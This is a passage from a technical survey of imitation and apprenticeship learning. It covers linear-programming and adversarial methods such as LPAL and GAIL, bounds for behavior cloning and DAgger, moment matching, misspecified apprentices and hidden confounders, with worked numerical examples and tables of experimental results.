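| Each between −1 and 1 | Sum of the absolute feature differences | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The quantity in the first row can be negative when the apprentice beats the expert on every feature, so it is not strictly a distance. If the class contains every reward between −1 and 1, the shortfall is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures.

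Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found the same connection in maximum-entropy IRL. If the learner fits a reward with no restrictions and then trains a policy on it, the policy's occupancy measure equals the expert's. If the learner penalizes some rewards, the policy instead minimizes a distance between the two occupancy measures, which depends on the penalty, minus a bonus for entropy. When only the policy is needed, the learner can therefore minimize this distance without first finishing the IRL step.

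Matching the expert's recordings exactly is a bad target when the apprentice has only a few of them. In a large environment, the recordings miss almost every combination of state and action, so an apprentice that matched them exactly would avoid everything the expert didn't happen to do while being recorded.

### One linear program instead of many planning problems

Syed, Bowling and Schapire use the flow constraints to solve the game behind MWAL in a single step. Their method, *Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning* (LPAL), finds the numbers ρ(s, a) and a margin B that solve:

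maximize B, subject to B ≤ V_i(ρ) − V_i(expert) for every feature i

Here V_i is the total of feature i, and ρ must be non-negative and satisfy the flow constraints. The largest possible B is the game value v*, so LPAL has MWAL's guarantee without needing a mixed policy.

Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's value. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 features, LPAL took 589 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 1,470. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the times were 11 and 1,128 seconds.

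LPAL did worse when the expert was poor. In a driving simulator, each of three experts was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. The researchers averaged the value of each policy over 10,000 random weightings:

| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

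Each expert is optimal for one allowed weighting, so v*, the best worst-case margin over the expert, is zero. LPAL can return any policy that achieves this margin, whereas MWAL seems more likely to return lexicographic optima, which also do well on the other features.

LPAL still needs the transition probabilities, and it has one variable for every state-action pair. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) reduces the number of variables by writing the occupancy measure as a weighted sum of a few chosen basis functions. This sum may contain negative numbers or violate the flow constraints, so the method allows violations and adds a penalty for them to the distance from the expert's feature expectations. The resulting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. At each step, the algorithm samples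 one state-action pair and one further state to estimate the direction in which to change the weights.

The number of steps in Kamoutsi and colleagues' bound depends on the number of basis functions and not directly on the number of states. The bound compares the apprentice with the best policy that the basis functions can express, and it multiplies that policy's constraint violations by at least 1/ε. The engineer therefore has to choose basis functions that come very close to a good occupancy measure. Their method uses the transition probabilities in every update, so it helps with large problems but not with unknown environments.

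### A small step instead of a planner

Ho and colleagues replaced the planner with *policy gradients*, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its reward. The policy can be a neural network, and the method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its average feature totals.
2. Find the reward in the class under which the policy falls furthest short of the expert.
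3. Adjust the network slightly to earn more of that reward.

When the weight vector has length at most 1, step 2 finds the worst weights by subtracting the policy's feature expectations from the expert's and rescaling the result to length 1. Starting from Clumsy, the worst weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for safety, which is the projection method's first guess on a different scale. The projection method would then find the best policy for this reward, while the gradient method takes a small step towards it and recomputes the weights.

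The apprentice doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because it only has to run its policy and observe what happens. But its estimates of the gradient are noisy, and a large step in the wrong direction can ruin the policy. A version called IM-TRPO therefore limits how much the action probabilities can change at each step. In a task where the agent had to catch some moving targets and avoid others, IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly, while the version without the limit learned far more slowly.

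However, this approach may converge to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small adjustment improves even though much better ones exist. Value is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the parameters of a network, so the problem is no longer convex. In 64 by 64 gridworlds, where LPAL finds the global optimum, the policy-gradient method reached at least 98% of LPAL's performance. This is encouraging, but the grids were small enough for the researchers to compute the gradients exactly.

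A policy that is only a local optimum can still have a guarantee. If the features are known, the apprentice can measure after training how far its feature expectations are from the expert's. If the distance is small, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies however the apprentice found the policy. But the method can't guarantee before training that the distance will become small.

Ho and colleagues also trained IM-TRPO to imitate three driving styles from 610 sensor readings. In each cell, the first figure is the human's and the second is the apprentice's.

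| Style | Average speed (km/h) | Seconds behind another car | Seconds in front of another car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158 / 148 | 3.5 / 4.2 | 16.7 / 9.2 |
| Evasive | 150 / 110 | 4.5 / 4.6 | 2.8 / 3.9 |
| Tailgater | 115 / 98 | 99.5 / 71.4 | 7.0 / 12.3 |

The styles are recognizable, but the apprentice was slower than the expert in all three, and 40 km/h slower in the evasive one. An engineer still designed the features.

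### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In 2016, Ho and Ermon removed the hand-chosen features as well. Their method, GAIL, uses a second neural network as its classifier. The output of this *discriminator*, D(s, a), estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the apprentice. The two networks have opposite aims:

minimize over π, maximize over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

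The first two terms are the discriminator's score on the apprentice's pairs and on the expert's. H(π) is the policy's entropy, and λ sets how much the method rewards random behavior. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one task. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the apprentice's policy and collect the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to classify these pairs and the expert's more accurately.
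3. Adjust the policy to lower its total cost, where each pair costs log D(s, a), under the same limit on step size as in IM-TRPO.

The best discriminator outputs D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the apprentice and the expert. If the expert takes an action three times as often as the apprentice, D is 1/4 and the cost is log(1/4) = −1.39, compared with log(3/4) = −0.29 if the apprentice takes it three times as often as the expert. The apprentice therefore lowers its cost by shifting toward actions it takes less often than the expert does. When the two occupancy measures are equal, D is 1/2 everywhere, so the cost no longer favors any action.

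With the best discriminator, the score equals the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the occupancy measures, plus a constant. This divergence is zero only when the measures are identical. If both measures are rescaled to sum to 1 and the divergence between them is then J, the apprentice's shortfall is at most √J / (1 − γ) for every reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a divergence of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1, out of a maximum value of 10.

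In practice, nothing ensures that J becomes small. Both networks learn in small steps from limited data and may converge to a poor solution. J is also hard to measure. If the discriminator can't distinguish the apprentice from the expert, their behavior may be the same, or the discriminator may be too weak to detect the difference.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. Their experts had learned from the true rewards, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it had. It matched the expert on the humanoid, where behavior cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behavior cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a robot arm.

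Ho and Ermon also ran the policy-gradient method with the two linear reward classes. On a four-legged robot called Ant, both versions did worse than choosing actions at random. They argue that such failures are likely when no reward in the class explains the expert's behavior well, because the method can then capture only part of what the demonstrations show.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many trial runs, about as many as it took to train the experts from the true reward. Bhattacharyya and colleagues later applied GAIL to recordings of real highway traffic. They added knowledge about driving to the reward signal, so the method again relied partly on what an engineer wrote by hand.

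### A richer reward class needs more demonstrations

A discriminator can represent far more rewards than a weighted sum of a few features, so the true reward is more likely to be among them. But even a neural network can fail to represent the true reward, for example if passengers care about comfort and the recordings contain nothing about it, and the apprentice then loses its guarantee.

The price of a larger class is that the apprentice has to estimate the expert's value under more rewards. Suppose the class contains |R| rewards and the total reward of a run is always between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all the estimates are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

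ln(2|R|/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a class of 1,000 rewards requires 530 demonstrations and a class of a million requires 875. The increase is small because the bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, but neural networks represent enormous classes. If a network has 10,000 parameters and each can take 1,000 values, the formula gives about 3.5 million demonstrations. Real networks often need much less data than such counts suggest, and the bound doesn't explain why.

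In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) prove a sharper version. The main term in their bound on the number of demonstrations is σ_E² log|R| / ε², where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward under the least favorable reward in the class. The apprentice therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the expert's total reward varies little. They also show that, in the worst case, any method needs at least a constant times σ_E²/ε² demonstrations. It remains open whether the factor log|R| is also necessary.

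### Avoiding what the expert never tried

Policy gradients and GAIL handle unknown environments by trial and error, without a guarantee of global success. Syed and Schapire outlined a way to keep the guarantee using only the demonstrations:

1. Count how often the expert took each action in each state.
2. For frequent pairs, estimate the probabilities of the next states from the recordings.
3. For all other pairs, assume that the action leads to a "dead state".
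4. Run MWAL in this model.

The model is pessimistic only if the dead state cannot be left and scores as badly as any real state on every feature. The model then underestimates the value of policies that leave familiar ground, but is nearly accurate for the expert, who seldom does so. An apprentice that does well compared with the expert in the model therefore does about as well or better in reality. Syed and Schapire state that the construction adds only an error of order ε to MWAL's guarantee.

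The number of demonstrations that they require is of order

|S|³|A| / (8ε³) · ln(|S|³|A| / (δε)) + |S||A| ln(2|S||A|/δ)

For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about ten billion. Pessimism also limits what the apprentice can gain, because the model treats a turn the expert never took as a dead end, even if it leads to a better road.

### Exploring without a reward

An apprentice that can make trial runs may instead be optimistic, assuming that an unfamiliar action will have the best outcome its data allow. If the assumption is right, the action was worth trying, and if not, the apprentice learns something about the environment. This makes sense in a simulator, but on a real road an unfamiliar action might cause a crash.

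*Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an optimistic method for environments where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. With N demonstrations and K trial runs, the apprentice's average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many of both. The paper also gives a pessimistic method for an apprentice that can't explore but has extra recordings of someone else's behavior. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) considers an apprentice that sees only the features along the expert's path. It gives the first bound of order 1/ε² for this setting on both the demonstrations and the trial runs needed to come within ε of the expert's performance.

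Li and colleagues' method, MB-AIL, extends such guarantees to general classes of rewards and environments. After each trial run, it updates the reward to favor the expert over the apprentice's past policies. It then keeps every model of the environment that fits the trial runs almost as well as the best one, and picks the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted reward. At the end, it returns a mixture of all the policies it tried.

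This guarantee requires the reward class to contain the true reward, the model class to contain the real environment, and the policy class to contain the optimal policy. The theorem also assumes that the apprentice can find the best policy and model, which is a harder planning problem than the one Abbeel and Ng's planner had to solve.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers an apprentice that cannot represent the expert's policy. Comparing every pair of policies can still find a good one from a reasonable amount of data, but no computer could make that many comparisons for a policy class as large as a neural network's. The paper also proves that, in general, no method can guarantee success with a number of trial runs that grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

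Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version of MB-AIL with 64 demonstrations per task. OPT-AIL is an earlier optimistic method that does not learn a model of the environment. The table gives average total rewards over three training runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

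The learned model made a large difference only on the humanoid. GAIL reached 27% of the expert's reward there, although it had matched the expert in Ho and Ermon's experiments. The two teams trained it separately, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that GAIL's success depends heavily on the details of training.

### Faster rates from two penalties

Most practical methods, including GAIL, add penalties that keep the reward or the policy from becoming too extreme. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that penalties can also reduce the data needed. Earlier methods for general classes, including OPT-AIL and MB-AIL, need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations and 1/ε² trial runs in the worst case. The new method, *Dually Regularized AIL*, needs on the order of 1/ε of each, even if the expert acts randomly. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 instead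 of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. However, ε for the new method measures the error in a penalized objective, not the apprentice's shortfall.

One penalty, with strength α, grows with the square of the reward. The other, with strength τ, grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, which might choose actions at random or come from behavior cloning.

A simplified case shows why squares help. Suppose the true difference between the expert and the apprentice on some feature is g, and the method looks for the weight w that maximizes

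gw − αw²/2

The best weight is g/α. If sampling noise changes the measured difference to g + e, the chosen weight becomes (g + e)/α, which lowers the objective by e²/(2α). With N demonstrations, e is typically of order 1/√N, so the loss is of order 1/N. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to e. The penalty on the policy similarly makes the loss from a wrong estimate of an action's value proportional to the square of the error.

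In each round, the method does the following:

1. Estimate the value of every action under the current reward by regression on all past trial runs, adding a bonus where data are scarce.
2. Set the probability of each action in proportion to its probability under the reference policy times exp(Q/τ), where Q is the estimated value.
3. Run this policy once.
4. Update the reward using the new run and the original demonstrations.

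The final apprentice is again a mixed policy. The method reuses the same demonstrations in every round, so the learned rewards depend on the noise in those demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues handle this dependence by bounding the error for all pairs of rewards in the class at once.

The theorem assumes a convex class of bounded rewards and *Bellman completeness*, which means that the regression can represent the exact target in step 1 for every reward in the class and every estimate of later values. This is stronger than assuming that the regression can represent the true value function. The reward class and the regression's function class must also be limited in size and in how often two functions that nearly agree on earlier state-action pairs can differ on a new one.

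Zhou and colleagues point out that the faster rate doesn't contradict the known lower bounds, because those bounds apply to the ordinary shortfall. The definitions imply that, over H steps, the ordinary shortfall can exceed the penalized error by up to αH/2 plus τ times the expert's own distance from the reference policy. With ten steps, α = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the first term alone allows a shortfall of 5 out of a possible 20.

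Making α and τ proportional to ε shrinks both terms. But the required numbers of demonstrations and trial runs contain 1/α and 1/τ as well as 1/ε, so they are then on the order of 1/ε² again.

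## Is copying the expert's actions just as good?

Behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's actions, needs no features, planner or trial runs. In the classical analysis, the apprentice's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. Newer results limit this quadratic growth to narrower conditions, which depend mainly on whether the apprentice can represent the expert's policy.

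### How small errors grow

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learned to steer a car in a video game from pictures of the screen. Its errors were about as small on new pictures from the human's driving as on the training pictures, yet it kept driving off the road. Whenever it steered slightly wrong, the car drifted from the center. The human had rarely driven there, so the model had few similar pictures to learn from and made more errors, which took the car to the edge.

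Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the apprentice's error rate on the states that the expert visits, averaged over the steps. Then:

cost(apprentice) ≤ cost(expert) + H²ε

For a deterministic expert, the proof is short. By the union bound, the probability that the apprentice departs from the expert's actions at least once in a run is at most Hε. A run with a departure earns at most H less reward than the expert's would.

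Suppose the apprentice errs with probability 0.001 at each step, and after its first error it never recovers and loses 1 unit of reward per step. The table compares this with errors that each lose 1 unit of reward and have no lasting effect.

| Steps per trip | Average cost, no lasting effect | Average cost, lost after first error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples the figure in the last column. The bound for 100 steps is 10, and an apprentice reaches it if all its errors fall on the first step. An error probability of 0.1 on that step averages 0.001 per step over the 100 steps, and each error ruins the whole trip.

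### Asking the expert about the apprentice's mistakes

One remedy is to train a separate policy for each step. The apprentice drives the first step with the policy it has learned, and then the expert takes over. The expert's next actions become the training data for step two. Each policy then learns from the kind of state it will meet. But a drive with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies.

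Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a more practical method called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run it and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

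At the end, the apprentice keeps whichever policy did best on validation data. Its guarantee depends on the *recoverability constant* u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the apprentice has error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, then:

cost(apprentice) ≤ cost(expert) + uHε

We can see why by replacing the expert with the apprentice one step of the run at a time. Each of the H replacements adds at most u when the two disagree, which happens with probability ε on average.

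If the expert can always get the car back on course with an extra loss of 5 (u = 5), DAgger's bound for 100 steps and ε = 0.001 is 0.5, compared with 10 for cloning. If the first error sends the car over a cliff, u is about 100 and DAgger's bound is also about 10.

The two bounds also use different error rates. Cloning has to predict the expert's actions only on the expert's states, while DAgger needs a single policy that predicts them well on all the states collected during training. After enough rounds, on the order of uH up to logarithmic factors, DAgger's error rate is close to that of the best policy in its class on those states, so the bound is of little use if even that policy predicts poorly.

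Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human steered, and a linear model learned to predict the steering from a 25 by 19 pixel version of the screen. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the human's laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. By Bagnell's count, the cloned kart fell off three or four times per lap. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's kart no longer fell off.

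In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The Mario trained by copying the expert's actions often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and never showed how to get free. The Mario trained with DAgger covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 distance units in each stage.

DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training and can say what it would do in situations it didn't choose. The expert's labels also can't make up for abilities the policy lacks. Bagnell describes a drone that flew through a forest nearly as well as a human pilot after DAgger training. But it would sometimes dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. The policy reacted only to the current view, so Bagnell suggested adding memory.

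### Good experts are easier to copy

Many experts don't always take the same action in the same state. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, published in 2010, allow for this. Their apprentice always takes one fixed action in each state at each step, and at every step that action differs from the expert's with probability at most ε. If the reward in each state lies between 0 and R_max, then:

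V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − 2√ε H²R_max

The square root comes from dividing the states into two groups. A state is clear if the expert takes the apprentice's action there with probability at least 1 − √ε. At every step, the expert is in a clear state with probability at least 1 − √ε, because otherwise the error rate would exceed ε. The apprentice loses at most √ε H²R_max by ignoring the expert's rare alternatives in clear states, and at most that much again in the other states.

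A second theorem covers experts that are close to optimal:

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − 4εH³R_max − Δ

Here Δ is the value that the expert loses relative to the best policy. Suppose an optimal driver picks at random between two lanes in every state. No apprentice can predict the lane more than half the time, so the error rate is at least 1/2. But both lanes must be optimal, so an apprentice that always picks one of them loses nothing. For a poor driver, a disagreement might instead mean that the apprentice has copied the worse of two actions.

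With ten steps, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.0001, the apprentice can lose at most 2 out of a maximum of 10 under the general bound, and at most 0.4 plus Δ under the bound for good experts. Halving the general bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter, while halving the error rate is enough to halve the second bound, apart from Δ. Because the second bound contains the factor H³, it is smaller only at low error rates. Even for an optimal expert, ε must be below 1/(4H²), or 0.0025 for ten steps.

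### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty without any help from the expert during training. Their version minimizes the *log-loss*, which means that it chooses the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. This is already common practice. The theorem has three conditions:

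- The expert is deterministic, and the apprentice's finite policy class Π contains the expert's policy.
- The apprentice has n independent demonstrations.
- The total reward of a run always lies between 0 and R.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The number of steps affects the bound only through R and the size of the policy class. With 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, 848 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 10% of R, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with the number of steps.

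The argument is simplest when every policy in the class Π is deterministic. Let p be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in a run. Each demonstration reveals a disagreement with probability p, and minimizing log-loss rules out any policy that gives a recorded action probability zero. A policy therefore remains after n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining policy has p at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

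The value of p is also the same whether the expert or the apprentice chooses the actions, since their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The apprentice therefore disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction p of its own runs, and loses at most R in each of those. What happens after the first disagreement doesn't affect the bound, which already allows for losing the whole run's reward. Foster and colleagues extend this reasoning to classes that include random policies.

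Ross and Bagnell's theorem is still true, but it assumes a given error rate per step. At a fixed rate of 0.001, the chance of an error during a trip nearly doubles when the trip lengthens from 100 steps to 200. In the newer theorem, the upper bound on that chance depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of the class, and longer trips don't raise it if the class stays the same.

The policy class Π stays manageable if the apprentice uses one rule, or one neural network, for all steps. If it learns a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H, and with R = H the penalty is again quadratic in H. DAgger can then do better, since its bound has u in place of R.

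With shared rules, expert labels bring no such general gain. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a u of only 1. For some choice of expert and reward, every method loses at least a constant times H/n on average, even if it can query the expert during its own runs. So no interactive method can beat cloning's rate for all policy classes, though it may for particular ones.

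Experts that randomize their actions are harder to copy. The main error is of order √(σ² ln|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected total reward. Halving this error takes four times as many demonstrations. When each step can earn up to 1, the apprentice may need on the order of H² demonstrations, even if it can query the expert.

In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed constant as the runs grew longer. The apprentice's regret against the expert did not rise significantly with the number of steps, but it did rise in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex network. Each apprentice had the same network architecture as its expert, so the experiments met the realizability condition by design.

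Under the theorem's conditions, the shortfall must shrink towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows. In the racing experiment, however, the cloned kart kept falling no matter how many laps it learned from, so at least one condition must have failed. Realizability is the most likely one, since a person's steering is almost certainly not an exact linear function of 475 pixels.

The penalty can return when the class does not contain the expert's policy. If the best policy in the class has an error rate of ε₀ on the expert's states, ordinary cloning can lose on the order of RHε₀ even with unlimited data. With R = H = 100 and ε₀ = 0.001, RHε₀ is 10, as in the first example.

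### Matching rewards or action values

An apprentice that makes trial runs can find out which of its errors do a lot of harm. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of using this information. A *moment*, such as a feature expectation, is the average of some function over a policy's runs. The function can be a reward or an *action value*, which is the total reward to come after taking an action and then following a given policy. The apprentice tries to match the expert on whichever function in a class gives the largest mismatch, and ε is the mismatch per step that remains, measured on a common scale.

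| What the apprentice matches | What it needs | Worst-case shortfall, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Trial runs | εH |
| Action values on the expert's states | Recordings only | εH² |
| Action values on its own states | Trial runs and expert labels | εuH |

GAIL belongs in the first row, behavior cloning in the second and DAgger in the third. Each row also assumes that the function class contains the relevant true function and that the apprentice can represent the expert's policy.

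The cliff example shows where the extra factor H comes from. Suppose the apprentice falls at the first step of a 100-step trip with probability 0.1 and can't climb back. Its average error on the expert's states is 0.001 per step. But in its own trial runs, it spends 10% of its time at the bottom, so a method that matches rewards measures a mismatch of about 0.1. To reduce that mismatch to 0.001, the method must reduce the chance of falling to about 0.001.

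This makes reward matching harder. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With four actions and ten steps, a method that matches rewards may have to search 4¹⁰ paths, or about a million. A method that matches action values on a fixed set of states chooses among four actions ten times, which is 40 options in total.

In experiments on a simulated half-cheetah, a reward-matching method found a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed, although cloning caught up with enough data. In another test, a drone had to fly through a simplified forest by imitating an expert that passed trees on either side. DAgger learned the average of left and right and flew into the first tree. A version that matched action values got through because it could treat a swerve in either direction as good.

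### When the apprentice cannot do what the expert does

A robot's body or sensors may rule out an exact copy of a human expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* mentions self-driving cars that can't recognize hand gestures at intersections. The paper gives a bound for its pairwise comparison method, which is too slow for large policy classes. If the class is finite and the apprentice knows the transition probabilities, its shortfall with N expert samples is at most

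3D/(1 − γ) + Õ( √(ln(|Π|/δ)/N) / (1 − γ) )

D is the distance from the expert's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1, to the nearest one the apprentice can achieve. Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.9 and D = 0.05, the first term is 1.5 out of a maximum value of 10. More demonstrations reduce only the second term.

For larger problems, the paper speeds up reward matching by starting the apprentice's practice runs at states from the expert's recordings instead of at the start of the task. In the tree, the apprentice can then practice the last decision first and work backwards, without searching every path. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

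But the expert's states may be the wrong ones for this apprentice to practice in. A humanoid robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get that far by itself. Or it might bring a peg close to a hole, as the expert did, but fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

The paper proves that practicing at the expert's states still avoids the quadratic penalty if the policies available to the apprentice allow nearly the best improvements there, whatever the reward. It also proves that the guarantee improves when the apprentice practices at states from other recordings too, such as those of less skilled robots, if these recordings cover the states its best available policy would visit. In continuous control and locomotion tasks with several kinds of mismatch, the extra recordings helped when they covered those states better.

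### Learning values instead of habits

Copying a driver's elaborate habit of choosing between equally good lanes may take a large model, while a small model can represent the two lanes as having equal value. Viano and colleagues therefore assume that the apprentice's class of action-value functions F contains the expert's, but they don't require its policy class to contain the expert's policy.

Their method, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time:

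1. Run the rules learned so far to reach step h.
2. Ask the expert what it would do in the states reached there.
3. Find a rule for step h that does nearly as well as the expert's actions under every value function in F.
4. Fix this rule and move on to the next step.

Fixing the earlier rules keeps the mix of states at step h constant while the apprentice learns what to do there. If a run's total reward is at most M and there are |A| actions, OVI comes within ε of the expert after a number of queries of order

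H⁵M⁴ ln|A| ln(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

up to further logarithms. For ten steps, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor H⁵/ε⁴ alone is a billion, so the formula is not a practical estimate. Its main point is that the number of queries depends on the complexity of the value functions and not on that of the expert's policy.

Viano and colleagues also prove that an apprentice can't get this result from recordings alone. Without stronger assumptions, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies. An apprentice that takes the other good lane may arrive somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it can find out what the expert would do only by querying the expert.

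The experiments used standard control tasks and an expert network 64 units wide. Cloning and another offline method each received ten demonstrations, while OVI and DAgger received ten rounds of expert labels. OVI outperformed the others, and its advantage was greatest when the apprentice's network was much smaller than the expert's. The same difficulty of learning from a larger expert arises when a small language model learns from a larger one.

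Interaction can also help when the expert's policy is complicated at only one step. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is random and hard to model, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, while the number of demonstrations needed for cloning grows with the complexity of the first step.

### When the expert knows more than the apprentice

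Recordings can mislead an apprentice if they leave out something that influenced the expert. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise during the holidays. A program that learns from records that omit the season might conclude that higher prices always increase sales.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) treat this as an imitation problem with two hidden influences. The pricing expert knows about seasonal demand, but the records don't include it. Operating costs change the final price, but the expert doesn't know them when setting the profit margin. The apprentice should respond to demand as the expert does, without treating the effect of costs as part of the expert's policy.

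Suppose the expert always aims for $200, and fuel costs move the actual price up or down by $20 for several days at a time. Yesterday's price then predicts today's well, and more data would only confirm this, so a clone may learn to repeat yesterday's price. Once the clone sets prices itself, it keeps adding old fuel surcharges after costs have fallen.

The method of Shao and colleagues, DML-IL, relies on two assumptions. The unknown costs must simply add to the expert's intended action, with an average of zero, and they must be unrelated to costs k or more steps earlier. The older part of the history then carries no information about today's costs, although it may still carry some about demand. The method has two stages:

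1. Learn to generate plausible recent histories and actions from the history up to k steps ago.
2. Train the policy to predict the generated actions from the generated histories.

In the first stage, the older history acts as an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that helps to predict the policy's input but is unrelated to the noise. If the policy's remaining error is ε, its shortfall against a deterministic expert is at most

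H²(cνε + 2d)

The number c measures how sensitive the noise distribution is to small shifts, and ν grows as the older history becomes less predictive of the recent history. The distance d measures how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the history, so even a perfectly fitted policy can lose up to 2dH².

In a simulated ticket market, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, DML-IL came closest to the expert. Cloning earned little more than a random policy, even when it used the full history. A method that corrected for costs but didn't account for demand performed between the two. At k = 20, DML-IL did about as well as that method, because history from 20 steps ago contains little information about current demand. The ranking was similar in three simulated robot tasks with a hidden target speed and wind-like noise.

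An engineer generally can't confirm the value of k from the data, and the noise may not be additive, as Shao and colleagues point out for healthcare. Matching moments directly doesn't solve the problem because, as *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) notes, an apprentice can't evaluate functions of a context it doesn't observe.

But hidden information doesn't always prevent an exact copy. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a driver who hears car horns, while the recordings contain only video. In one version, the apprentice can still reproduce the driver's decisions perfectly from what its cameras show. If the side cameras are removed, whether it can do so has to be worked out again. For single decisions, *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact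 test for whether imitation is feasible, based on a diagram of which variables influence which.

The hidden conditions may also change between training and use. If most of the ticket records come from holidays, an apprentice that works all year will face a different mix of demand. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when the true reward depends on a hidden context whose distribution has shifted, demonstrations alone can't determine the right policy, and the errors can be catastrophic.

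### What each method assumes

Cloning can be as good as the alternatives if the apprentice can represent the expert's policy, observes what the expert observes and shares its rules across steps. The other methods relax some of these conditions, or reduce the damage when one fails, but they require other conditions.

| Method | What it requires | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with log-loss | A policy class that contains the expert's policy | Trial runs, expert labels and a reward class |
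| DAgger | Expert labels, recoverable mistakes and a policy that predicts well on the apprentice's own states | An exact match to the expert's policy |
| Reward matching | Trial runs, a class that contains the true reward and a possibly very large search | Expert labels and recoverable mistakes |
| Reward matching from chosen states | A simulator that can start anywhere and recordings of states that suit the apprentice | The full search and an exact match to the expert's policy |
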